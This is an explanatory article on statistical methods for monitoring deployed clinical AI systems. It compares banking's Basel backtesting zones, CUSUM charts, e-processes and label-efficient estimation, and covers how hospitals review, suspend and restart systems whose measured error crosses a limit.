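Suppose a hospital has set a limit of 1.5 per cent on severe errors and counts 18 among the 1,000 patients its system handled in March. The measured rate of 1.8 per cent is above the limit, but the true rate, meaning the long-run rate for the same kinds of patients, may not be. If the true rate were 1.2 per cent, the hospital would still see 18 or more severe errors in about 6 per cent of months, and if it were 2.4 per cent, the hospital would see 18 or fewer in about one month in eight.

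### Two burdens of proof

A hospital can raise an alarm only when the data show that the true rate is above the limit, or whenever the data fail to show that it is below the limit. At the usual 5 per cent error level, the first rule requires at least 23 severe errors in 1,000 patients, because a system exactly at the limit would reach 23 in only 3 per cent of months. The second rule raises an alarm unless there are 8 or fewer. With 18 severe errors in March, only the second rule raises an alarm.

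| True severe-error rate | Alarm if excess must be shown (23 or more) | Alarm if compliance must be shown (9 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | Practically never | 67% of months |
| 1.5% | 3% | 96% |
| 2.0% | 28% | Nearly always |
| 3.0% | 92% | Always |

The first rule helps keep useful systems in use, which benefits both patients and the manufacturer. The second protects patients from harmful systems but puts small hospitals at a disadvantage. With 250 patients, a system passes the second rule only if it causes no severe errors, so a system with a true severe-error rate of 1.0 per cent would fail 92 per cent of the time.

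Most published monitoring methods use the first rule, often without discussing the choice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* uses a test that treats the system as acceptable until the data contradict this. The user chooses how large a drop in performance to tolerate, and should base that choice on what is clinically meaningful.

The better rule depends on what the alarm triggers. Suppose an alarm switches the system off, and the fallback has a severe-error rate of 1.2 per cent. Switching off a system with a true rate of 1.0 per cent causes 2 extra severe errors per 1,000 patients, while keeping one with a rate of 2.0 per cent causes 8. If those are the only two possible rates, the hospital should switch the system off once it puts the chance of the higher rate above one in five. This standard requires far less evidence than proof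 that the rate is too high, but more than a failure to show compliance. If an alarm only starts a review of patient records, the hospital can accept many more false alarms.

A hospital can also use both rules. In the example, it would take no action at 8 or fewer severe errors, investigate at 9 to 22, and take stronger action at 23 or more.

### The Basel rules for banks

Banking has a system of graded alarms, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed in 1996. A bank's trading model produces a value at risk (VaR) each day, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an exception. An accurate model produces an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

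The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates for every possible cut-off.

| Reject the model at | Accurate models wrongly rejected | Missed if true rate is 2% | Missed if true rate is 3% | Missed if true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 exceptions | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
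| 10 exceptions | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A cut-off of 5 exceptions wrongly rejects 10.8 per cent of accurate models and misses 43.9 per cent of those whose true exception rate is 2 per cent. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. The Committee rejected a single threshold because no cut-off keeps both errors low.

It uses three zones instead: green for 0 to 4 exceptions, amber for 5 to 9, and red for 10 or more. Amber starts at the first number where an accurate model has at least a 95 per cent chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer, and red starts where that chance reaches 99.99 per cent. A green result does not show that a model is accurate, because 43.9 per cent of models with twice the proper exception rate also fall in the green zone.

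A multiplier in the bank's capital requirement increases with the number of exceptions. It is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 at 5 exceptions to 1.92 at 9, and reaches 2.00 in the red zone. The Committee chose these increases to restore the model's intended coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98 per cent of days instead of 99. If losses follow a normal distribution, multiplying the model's risk figure by about 1.13 restores 99 per cent coverage, and 1.50 times 1.13 is 1.70. The Committee also allowed for extreme losses being more common than a normal distribution implies.

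Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank must document and explain every exception. In the amber zone, supervisors can ask for more information about the model before acting, and they can ban a model with severe faults. In the red zone, they raise the multiplier automatically or withdraw permission to use the model.

Individual trading desks face a simpler rule, with a fallback known in advance. A desk has to calculate its capital with the regulator's standard formula if it has more than 12 exceptions in 12 months, or more than 30 against a lower VaR set at the 97.5th percentile.

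Desks take longer to regain the use of a model than to lose it. They also have to pass a second test, which checks how closely the model's daily profits and losses follow those from the bank's own pricing systems. A desk that falls into the red zone on this test loses the use of its model until it reaches the green zone and has stayed within the limits on exceptions for the past 12 months.

The rules also let supervisors make an exception for crises that affect many banks at once, but only in "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances". Desks may then keep their models if they update them quickly. A pandemic would be the obvious parallel for hospitals.

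### Applying the table to patients

The table also applies to 250 patients and a permitted severe-error rate of 1 per cent. Five severe errors would put the system in the amber zone and ten would put it in the red. A system whose true rate had doubled to 2 per cent would stay green in 43.9 per cent of 250-patient windows and reach red in 3 per cent.

For the hospital's limit of 1.5 per cent, the same method starts amber at 7 severe errors and red at 13. A system with a true rate of 3 per cent, twice the limit, would then stay green in 37.5 per cent of windows. A larger window makes this kind of miss much less likely. With 1,000 patients and a permitted rate of 1 per cent, amber starts at 15 severe errors, and a system with a true rate of 2 per cent stays green in only about 10 per cent of windows.

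All these figures assume that severe errors occur independently, so that an error for one patient does not change the chance of an error for the next. This is often false in a hospital, where a broken laboratory feed can affect everyone on a ward. Suppose the 250 patients come in 50 groups of five, and in 1 group in 100 a fault harms all five. The true rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of 5 or more severe errors rises from 10.8 to 39.5 per cent, and the chance of 10 or more from 0.03 to 8.9 per cent. A red result would then be weak evidence that the rate had changed. The hospital could count faults instead of patients, or calculate the boundaries from records of how its errors cluster.

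The Basel rule on missing data would suit hospitals. If a bank cannot calculate its loss or its VaR for a day, that day counts as an exception. Under the same rule, a hospital with 2 severe errors and 3 patients whose outcomes it never learned would count 5 exceptions and enter the amber zone. This may be too harsh where patients often move away, but it removes any advantage in losing records.

Banks also count exceptions twice, once with their actual losses and once with the losses they would have had without any trading during the day, and use the higher count. A hospital could count both the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred if staff had followed every output. The second count would reveal a failing system even if alert nurses kept catching its errors.

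The precedent is less helpful for setting the limit itself. The bank's model implies a 1 per cent exception rate, and the supervisor checks the actual rate against it, so nobody has to decide whether 1 per cent is acceptable. A medical system has no such rate for severe errors unless somebody has already chosen one.

### Testing expected shortfall

Basel capital requirements now depend on expected shortfall, the banks' name for conditional value at risk (CVaR), but an exception is still a day on which losses exceed value at risk (VaR). A bank with three exceptions stays in the green zone even if each loss was ten times the VaR its model predicted.

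Value at risk (VaR) is easier to test than expected shortfall because the test only counts exceptions, the days when the loss exceeds VaR, and the expected count doesn't depend on how large the losses are. Testing expected shortfall requires the sizes of the losses in the tail, and at a tail level of 0.975 there are only about six of those a year.

According to MSCI, a company that sells risk analysis, a debate over whether expected shortfall can be tested also led the Basel Committee to propose in October 2013 that banks measure risk with expected shortfall but keep testing VaR. A quantity is "elicitable" if some scoring formula gives the best average score to whoever forecasts its true value. Squared error does this for the mean, but no formula does it for expected shortfall alone, so some people concluded that expected shortfall couldn't be tested properly.

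In *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2014), Acerbi and Szekely reply that elicitability matters for choosing between models, whereas a supervisor only has to check one. They propose three tests of expected shortfall that do not assume a particular model, and report that all three detect faults better than the standard VaR test. One needs no data beyond what banks already store.

*A Simple Traffic Light Approach to Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2018) keeps the three zones but gives each exception a weight between 0 and 1. A loss just beyond VaR gets a weight close to 0, one halfway into the predicted tail gets 0.5, and one beyond anything the model predicted gets 1. With 250 observations at a tail level of 0.975, the weights for an accurate model add up to about 3.1 on average. Amber starts at a total of 5.70 and red at 9.88.

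This test would work poorly with medical losses. It assumes that an accurate model's exceptions are spread evenly over the predicted tail, which cannot happen when every loss is 0, 10 or 100. It also weights each loss by how unlikely it was, not by its size. If the model predicted no loss above 100, a loss of 101 and one of 1,000 would both get a weight of 1.

### Looking every month

The Basel error rates apply to a single test on 250 observations. If a hospital tests its system every month with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. If it tests ten groups of patients separately each month, it runs 120 tests a year, and at least one false alarm is almost certain.

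The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the twelve tests, which leaves about 0.4 per cent for each. With 250 patients and a permitted rate of 1 per cent, this raises the cut-off from 6 severe errors to 8. The hospital then has fewer false alarms, mainly because the higher cut-off produces fewer alarms of any kind, and the share of windows in which a system with a rate of 2 per cent goes undetected rises from 61.6 to 86.9 per cent.

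Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated what happens without a correction for repeated checks. They generated up to 1,000 yes-or-no results and repeatedly calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound designed to be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The bound met that error rate when they checked it once, but when they kept checking as results came in, the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10 per cent. Dividing the allowed error among the checks made the bounds much looser than necessary, because this correction ignores the fact that successive checks share most of their data.

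### CUSUM charts

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries evidence over from one patient to the next instead of starting afresh each month. Suppose the hospital wants to distinguish a severe-error rate of 1.5 per cent, its limit, from one of 3 per cent. A severe error is twice as likely at the higher rate, while a patient without one is slightly less likely. On a logarithmic scale, one severe error is about 45 times as strong a piece of evidence as one patient without. The rule is therefore:

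- Start at 0.
- Add 45 points for each patient with a severe error.
- Subtract 1 point for each other patient, but never go below 0.
- Sound the alarm at 230 points.

At a severe error rate of 1.5 per cent, there are on average about 66 patients without a severe error between one error and the next. The score gains 45 points at each error and then loses about 66 before the next, so it keeps returning to 0. At 3 per cent, it loses only about 32 points between errors, so it gradually climbs.

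Two figures describe how such a chart performs. The average run length is the average number of patients before a false alarm, and the detection delay is the average number between a harmful change and the alarm. The approximate figures for this chart, starting from 0, are:

| True severe-error rate | Average number of patients before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | More than 100,000 |
| 1.5% | 8,500 |
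| 2.0% | 1,900 |
| 3.0% | 480 |

A hospital with 1,000 patients a month would detect a doubling of the permitted rate in about two weeks. A system that stayed at 1.0 per cent would cause a false alarm less than once every eight years. Moving the alarm to 276 points would roughly double the average run length at the limit, but also lengthen the detection delay at 3 per cent from 480 to about 600 patients.

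These figures again assume independent errors, and the points depend on the two rates the hospital chose to distinguish. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* cites a study that used CUSUM charts in medical AI, but the study tracked changes in the inputs, which may not have harmed anyone.

### E-processes and confidence sequences

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, whereas an e-process caps the chance of ever giving one, however often the hospital checks. An e-process is a running score that starts at 1, can't be negative, and on average does not grow as long as the system stays within its limit. The score is like the money of a gambler who bets, at fair or worse odds, that the limit has been exceeded.

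*On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) sets out the result behind the guarantee, Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. If the limit holds, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check the score after every patient and sound the alarm at 20, with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever giving a false alarm.

With the same two rates as before, each severe error doubles the score and each other patient reduces it by about 1.5 per cent. Six severe errors among the first 100 patients would bring the score to 15, and seven would bring it to 31, above the alarm threshold of 20. A single test planned for the hundredth patient would have raised an alarm at five errors, so being able to check at any time reduces sensitivity somewhat. If the true rate is 3 per cent from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 550 patients on average.

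The score is much slower to detect deterioration that begins later. After 2,000 patients at a rate of 1.0 per cent, the score has typically fallen below one ten-millionth. If the rate then rises to 3 per cent, it takes about 3,300 more patients for the score to reach 20, compared with 480 for the CUSUM chart. The chart is faster because its score cannot fall below 0, so a good record does not delay a later alarm.

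Podkopaev and Ramdas use a related tool called a confidence sequence, a series of confidence bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. Their procedure sets a limit by calculating an upper bound on the average loss before deployment and adding a tolerance. After each patient, it recalculates a lower bound on the average loss since deployment, and it raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the limit. A hospital can instead choose a fixed limit. The method requires losses to lie within a known range but assumes nothing else about their distribution, and it allows the patient population to change over time.

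In one experiment, a model was trained to recognise handwritten digits and then tested on images distorted in several ways. The alarm was meant to detect a rise of more than 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits consistently set it off, although this distortion looked the least harmful to the human eye. An alarm based on changes in the images could easily have reacted to less harmful distortions instead.

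When patients change gradually, the procedure tests the average loss since deployment, which responds slowly. Suppose the severe-error rate is 1 per cent for a year and then jumps to 3 per cent. Even with perfect data, the average since deployment would take another four months to pass 1.5 per cent.

To detect such changes sooner, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and sounding the alarm when any test does. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the guaranteed average run length is only 20 time points. That is reasonable if each time point is a monthly batch, but far too short to be useful if each is a single patient. The guarantee can be very conservative. The CUSUM chart above amounts to starting a new e-process after every patient and sounding the alarm at a score of about 34. Under the general guarantee, its average run length would be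 at least 34 patients, but the actual figure is about 8,500. A hospital should therefore simulate its own alarm rule instead of relying on the guarantee.

All of these methods detect large changes faster than small ones. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in average loss. Detection can be even slower near the limit, and a system slightly above it may run for years without an alarm.

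The mathematical guarantees also depend on a correctly constructed score. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that check a language model's answer as it appears and stop it if it goes wrong. One monitor built an e-process from probabilities estimated from past answers. With one of the two language models, it gave more false alarms than intended at the 5 and 10 per cent levels. Simple cut-offs tuned on past answers raised correct alarms earlier, though they sometimes caught fewer bad answers. The comparison covered individual answers rather than a system's performance over many patients, so it does not show which method a hospital should use.

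### E-processes for tail harm

*E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2022) applied e-processes to expected shortfall. According to Oestmann and Dickhaus, earlier tests often needed restrictive assumptions, worked only for a sample size fixed in advance, or had the intended error rate only in large samples. The new method avoids all three problems, and supervisors can stop testing at any time.

For a CVaR limit r, a tail level a and a VaR of c, the score for one patient with loss L is:

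max(L − c, 0) / ((1 − a)(r − c))

This score comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. If c is the true VaR and the true CVaR is within the limit, the average score is at most 1. The hospital then bets a small share of its running score on each patient.

This example uses a CVaR limit of 15 at a tail level of 0.95 and the losses of 0, 10 and 100 used for the two sepsis systems. Fewer than 5 per cent of system A's patients are harmed, so VaR is 0 and a patient's score is the loss divided by 0.75. If the hospital bets 0.6 per cent each time, the running score falls by 0.6 per cent for an unharmed patient and rises by 7 per cent for a longer stay in intensive care and by 79 per cent for a death. If both harms became twice as common as in system A, CVaR would rise from 11.2 to 22.4, and the running score would take about 2,700 patients to reach 20, even though 0.6 per cent is close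 to the best possible bet for this case.

A wrong VaR can cause false alarms. If 10 per cent of patients each had a loss of 10, the true CVaR would be 10, well within the limit. But if the formula used a VaR of 0, the average score would be 1.33, and the e-process would grow until it triggered an alarm. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) offers versions that need no VaR forecast but make more assumptions about how losses arise. One version assumes a constant forecast and independent losses from an unchanging distribution, conditions similar to those in a hospital with a fixed CVaR limit and a stable patient population. The paper applies its methods to the NASDAQ stock market.

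Ruodu Wang, who helped develop e-backtesting, expects it to be useful beyond banking, for any measure with a suitable score. In medicine, the main obstacle is still the small number of patients. Oestmann and Dickhaus study how large a sample the method needs to detect an underestimated expected shortfall (CVaR). A hospital should calculate this sample size before it adopts a CVaR limit.

### Late outcomes

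An alarm rule can use a patient's outcome only after it reaches the hospital's records, so the days or weeks this takes add to the detection delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure can accept outcomes late or in batches, but it cannot raise an alarm before they arrive.

Late outcomes can also distort the measured rate, because bad outcomes are often recorded first. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a severe error and the hospital learns of all 10 immediately, but by the end of the month it has final outcomes for only 500 of the other 990. Dividing 10 by the 510 known outcomes gives a rate of 2.0 per cent, which is above the limit of 1.5 per cent, although the true rate is 1.0 per cent. The hospital can avoid this by waiting the same number of days before counting each patient, even if it learns of a severe error sooner.

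Many outcomes are recorded only after extra work. A clinician usually has to read a patient's notes to decide whether a system caused severe harm. The CUSUM chart's detection delay of 480 patients applies only if every patient's notes are reviewed. If reviewers can read only 100 randomly chosen patients' notes a month, collecting 480 results takes almost five months. In that time the system handles 4,800 patients and, at a severe-error rate of 3 per cent, causes 72 more severe errors than the limit allows.

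### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of charts that clinicians have to read. A second model estimates the outcome for every patient, and clinicians check a random sample to measure its error. Suppose the second model flags severe errors in 16 of 800 unreviewed charts, or 2.0 per cent. In the 200 charts that clinicians also read, it flags 3 and they find 2, so it overestimates the rate by 0.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 1.5 per cent. Corrected estimates are right on average, however poor the second model is, provided that the reviewed charts are chosen at random and not, for example, because a family complained.

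The second model's quality affects the precision of the estimate. With a true severe-error rate of 1.0 per cent, 200 reviewed charts alone give a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. Adding a second model that finds 80 per cent of severe errors and falsely flags 2 patients in 1,000 reduces this to 0.57. A model that finds half and falsely flags 5 in 1,000 raises it to 0.79, which is worse than using no second model.

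*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by weighting the second model's predictions by how well they have matched the true labels so far. It combines the method with Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, so the limit on false alarms still applies under continuous monitoring.

One test used images that became steadily noisier, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The method that combines labelled and unlabelled images raised an alarm at about step 760, and the original method, which uses only true labels, at about step 800. A method without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Methods without true labels usually have to assume that the deployed model is well calibrated, which may be what the hospital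 wants to check.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that answered questions, including some from medical exams and research. Risk crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the other method at about step 530. The combined method shortened the delay by 12 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the first experiment. These gains are modest. In most of the tests, the researchers accepted a 25 per cent chance of ever giving a false alarm, and both methods would take longer with the more usual 5 per cent.

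Choosing charts by how uncertain their outcomes are can help more than choosing them with equal probability. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for hospitals that have several models of differing cost and accuracy. For each patient, the method selects which models to run and sets the probability that a clinician reads the chart, which is higher where the models are less reliable. In simulated data and three healthcare monitoring tasks, its confidence intervals were 10 to 40 per cent narrower than those of a similar method with one model, at budgets where the choice of model mattered. Narrowing the intervals by that much with ordinary random sampling would take 1.2 to 2.8 times as many labels.

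Those intervals are valid for a single look at a large sample, so a hospital that recalculated them every month would again have too many false alarms. Rare harms are also a problem, because the method gives more weight to charts that it was unlikely to select. If a patient had a 2 per cent chance of review and the clinician finds a severe error to which the models had assigned zero probability, that patient counts as 50. In a window of 1,000 patients, the estimated severe-error rate would jump by 5 percentage points. Giving every patient at least a 10 per cent chance of review would limit the jump to 1 point, but clinicians would have to read more charts that are probably unremarkable.

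## What a crossing means and how the review should run

An alarm is evidence that a measure has passed its limit, but it does not identify the cause. A broken laboratory feed, a new way of recording sepsis and a model that no longer works can all produce the same numbers. Each needs a different repair, and the wrong repair, such as retraining a sound model on faulty data, can make things worse.

Suppose a sepsis model predicted 50 cases among 1,000 patients in March and 75 occurred. A reviewer can test the possible causes in this order, starting with the ones that are quickest to check:

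| Possible cause | How to test it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Compare patients with complete and missing inputs, then score them again from the original records | Mend the data feed |
| Changed outcome recording | Apply the old definition to the new records | Use one definition throughout |
| Changed patients | Recalculate the measure for the old mix of patients | Often none, if each kind of patient faces the same risk as before |
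| Changed care | Compare treated and untreated patients who had the same prediction | State which risk the model predicts |
| Real failure of the model | Test it on recent patients after correcting for the other causes | Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw it |

In March, 200 of the patients had no result for one blood test. The model predicted 10 cases among them, but 34 occurred. Among the other 800, it predicted 40 cases and there were 41. Almost all of the gap is therefore among patients without the test result. Doctors may have skipped the test in patients who were already very ill, so this doesn't yet prove a data fault. If the laboratory's own system holds the 200 results and the model predicts about 34 cases once it has them, the fault was in the data feed.

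Finding a cause should close the review only if that cause accounts for the size of the gap. If the missing test had affected 20 patients and explained 3 of the 25 extra cases, the reviewer would have to keep looking. The hospital should base its immediate response on the likely harm, whether or not the reviewer has found the cause, because a patient who gets no warning is as badly off after a coding error as after a model failure.

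A real alarm can have several possible causes. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) simulated monitoring a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco. The monitoring chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. By then the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and exposure to the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart could not distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers conclude that a hospital would need a dedicated team to do so.

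### When treatment makes a working model look wrong

Suppose a model predicts a 30 per cent risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients a month. Doctors treat all of them, the treatment halves the risk, and 15 develop sepsis. In the hospital's records, the predicted risk is twice the observed rate, although 30 patients would have developed sepsis without treatment.

If an analyst recalibrates the model to match the records, it will predict 15 per cent for the next 100 such patients. That is below the hospital's decision threshold of 20 per cent, so doctors no longer treat them, and 30 develop sepsis. The recalibration has caused 15 extra cases a month. At the next review the predictions look too low, the analyst raises them to 30 per cent, and the cycle starts again.

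Treatment can also hide a real failure. If the patients' untreated risk rises to 60 per cent and treatment still halves it, 30 of the 100 develop sepsis, which matches the model's prediction of 30 per cent. These patients would add nothing to the ECE, even though the model now understates their untreated risk by half.

A written limit on calibration error has to state whether the model predicts a patient's risk with or without the treatment its prediction prompts. Doctors deciding whom to treat need the risk without treatment, but the hospital can observe untreated outcomes only in patients who weren't treated. Feng and colleagues prove that a hospital can monitor calibration using only those patients if one of two conditions holds.

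The first condition is that, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how the patients would have fared without treatment. The condition fails if doctors notice something the model doesn't use, such as a patient's colour or breathing, and leave the healthier-looking patients untreated.

The second condition allows for doctors' choices about whom to treat, as long as the bias they create stays constant. Suppose 18 per cent of untreated patients with a 30 per cent prediction used to develop sepsis, because doctors left the healthier ones untreated. If the figure is still 18 per cent, nothing suggests that the model's calibration has changed. If it rises to 28 per cent, the risk for everyone with that prediction has probably risen by 10 percentage points. The hospital can detect a change in calibration this way, but it can't tell whether the model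 was well calibrated to begin with.

The number of untreated patients may be too small for either approach. If doctors leave only 20 of the 100 patients untreated each month, the standard error of the sepsis rate among those 20 is about 10 percentage points, as large as the change in the example. Five months of data would reduce it to between 4 and 5 points.

Feng and colleagues also simulated doctors who trusted the model so much that they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent. This had little effect on the time to an alarm when risks changed among low-risk and high-risk patients alike, but it delayed the alarm substantially when the change was greatest among high-risk patients, because hardly any of them remained untreated. A hospital that expects this problem could withhold the model's recommendations for a random group of patients where that is ethical, though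 this would be hard to justify for an alert known to save lives.

Frequent retraining complicates the review further. In the nausea study, the researchers also retrained the model after every 10 patients and found no change in its calibration. But they began monitoring the retrained model only in October 2020, and the baseline covered the earlier months, including those when the other chart suggested a change. The result is therefore weak evidence that retraining solved the problem.

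### Graded responses

A hospital needs responses between doing nothing and switching the system off. For AI in pathology, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, recommend specifying in advance the thresholds for escalation, how the system behaves when it fails, and how people oversee it. IHI, a healthcare improvement organisation, describes hospitals that make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. With those roles in place, a hospital's plan might look like this, although the times would depend on how quickly the system can do harm:

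| Response | Who decides | How fast | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer watch, with more chart reviews | Data scientist | Next working day | Two windows in a row below the warning level |
| Investigation of the possible causes | All three leads | Within two days | A written explanation that accounts for the gap |
| Mandatory human review of every output | Clinical lead | Same day | A repair that works on new patients |
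| Recalibration | Independent panel, with the manufacturer | After the investigation | Good calibration in patients whose data did not go into the repair |
| Suspension | Any senior clinician on duty, with the panel confirming within three days | At once | The panel's decision to restart |

The hospital doesn't have to work through the responses in order. If a model has stopped receiving blood results, the hospital should suspend it without first monitoring it more closely for a month. If net benefit has fallen below the repair level but is still well above the withdrawal level, staff can keep using the model during the investigation.

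Mandatory human review protects patients only if reviewers catch the errors. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, gives the example of a clinician who has to look at an X-ray that an AI has already interpreted. A brief glance would satisfy that rule, but the hospital would not know how often such glances catch severe errors. It could estimate this by giving reviewers 50 test cases with known errors. If they caught 30, their true catch rate would probably be between 46 and 72 per cent. At 60 per cent, review would reduce a severe-error rate of 3 per cent to 1.2 per cent, if reviewers were as careful on the ward as in the test.

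Reviewers could also concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford method for AI that detects bleeding in the brain. Five additional models analyze the same scan, and the share that agree with the main model is used to measure confidence. The method doesn't require access to a commercial product's internal workings. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, low-confidence warnings consistently improved accuracy when the main model had found a bleed. When it had found none and bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the gains.

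Simple arithmetic explains the second result. If the AI clears 1,000 scans and misses a bleed in 5 of them, a warning that catches 60 per cent of the misses and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other scans will send 3 scans with bleeds and about 100 without back to the radiologist. Models can also agree and be wrong. The five models mostly failed on scans that radiologists find difficult too, such as those with very faint bleeding, where extra help would be most welcome.

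### Automatic or discretionary suspension

An automatic rule suspends the system whenever the alarm fires, which prevents delay and excuses. How much harm the suspension does depends on what the hospital uses instead. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a month and has ten alarms over several years, four of them caused by real faults. The system's severe-error rate is 3.0 per cent with a fault and 1.0 per cent without one. Each alarm suspends the system for a month.

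Under the discretion policy, staff judge crossings for themselves and, as in the earlier example, dismiss two of the four faults and five of the six false alarms. In each of the other three cases, they take two weeks to decide and then suspend the system for the rest of the month. The table compares both policies with leaving the system on all month.

| Severe-error rate of the fallback | Automatic suspension | Discretionary suspension |
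|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 60 fewer severe errors | 17 fewer |
| 1.7% | 10 fewer | About 10 fewer |
| 2.5% | 70 more | 2 or 3 more |

How well automatic suspension works depends heavily on the quality of the fallback. If the fallback is poor, false alarms send thousands of patients to worse care. Feng and colleagues cite research in which a sepsis alert called TREWS reduced organ failure and in-hospital deaths. A hospital that suspended TREWS over a false alarm could lose that benefit, but leaving a faulty alert running can lead to overuse of antibiotics.

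The hospital could suspend the system automatically only for faults that make the output meaningless, such as a missing input. For other faults, it would switch the system off after 48 hours unless a named person decides to keep it on and records the reason. This leaves room for judgement, but an ignored alarm still leads to suspension.

Suspension can also be partial. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes a hypothetical emergency department that uses AI to move urgent head scans up the queue. The tool is not approved for children, and a child with a brain haemorrhage waits several hours because the staff assume it covers everyone. The department then keeps the tool for adults and sends every child's head scan to the top of the list.

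A hospital needs a fallback ready whichever rule it uses. According to *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), Canada's directive on automated decisions requires backup systems or contingency plans for when the automated system is unavailable. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for removing a failing system safely, which would also apply if the company behind it went out of business. The paper suggests a short licence for a system that changes over time and that nobody can monitor, with the licence expiring unless the system passes a new validation.

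### Restarting a suspended system

Schabacker separates the authority to override a device from the authority to suspend it across a unit and the authority to restart it. Whoever repaired the device will want to believe the repair worked, so someone else should decide whether to restart it.

Before restarting, the hospital can run the system silently, so that it scores patients but staff don't see the results. Reviewers then judge which outputs would have led to severe harm. If they find none in 199 patients, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such errors is below a limit of 1.5 per cent. But a repaired system with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would pass that test only 37 per cent of the time. With 1,000 patients, the hospital can allow up to 8 severe errors, and the same system would pass 93 per cent of the time.

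The longer test keeps more patients on the fallback. If the fallback has a severe-error rate of 1.2 per cent, 1,000 patients suffer 7 additional severe errors during the test than with the repaired system. Silent running also can't show how staff will respond to the outputs, as Yousef and colleagues point out, so the hospital could restart on one ward and check staff responses there before extending the system to the others.

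### What hospitals do now

In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe how Mayo Clinic monitors Control Tower, a model that checks every inpatient at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, to find those who may need palliative care. Four members of the data science team take turns, a month at a time, checking the model every Monday and Thursday. The person on duty compares the past two weeks' predictions and 126 inputs with the model's training data. This takes 5 to 10 minutes when nothing is wrong.

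The team uses a colour code to tell clinicians about problems. Blue means normal operation, and green means a small change in layout. Yellow means that performance may have suffered, for instance because the scores are a day old, and clinicians decide whether to use them. Red means a serious error, such as a missing input, and clinicians should not use the tool until the team has fixed it.

Troponin tests, which detect heart damage, seemed to be getting rarer because the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that the model didn't recognise. The team linked the new code to the old input and did not have to retrain the model. A model that retrained itself automatically could have learned a false pattern from the missing tests. Faust and colleagues therefore advise fixing faults in the incoming data before considering retraining.

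Faust and colleagues list 14 errors from 2019 to 2023, and nearly all concern databases, servers, codes or software. This supports testing for data faults first. But the Mayo team does not record whether patients went on to receive palliative care, so it has no direct way to see a loss of accuracy. It planned to collect these outcomes, but other work took priority. Without them, Mayo cannot apply a limit on calibration error or CVaR to this model.

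The account also shows how hard it is to interpret drift without outcomes. The model's average prediction rose by 0.005 per cent a day, which Faust and colleagues call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the rise comes to about 3.7 points over two years, which may be a lot for a model whose predictions mostly lie near zero. The patients may have become sicker, or the model may have begun to overestimate their needs. The team has no fixed limit for when to act. Members email one another about any shift they notice and decide together, because one person may dismiss a 5 per cent shift that another considers urgent.

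*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's framework for monitoring all its AI systems. It covers whether a system is running properly, is still accurate and still benefits patients and clinicians. Each system's plan specifies the measures, when to review them, who has to act and what they should do. The reviews inform decisions to update, modify or retire systems.

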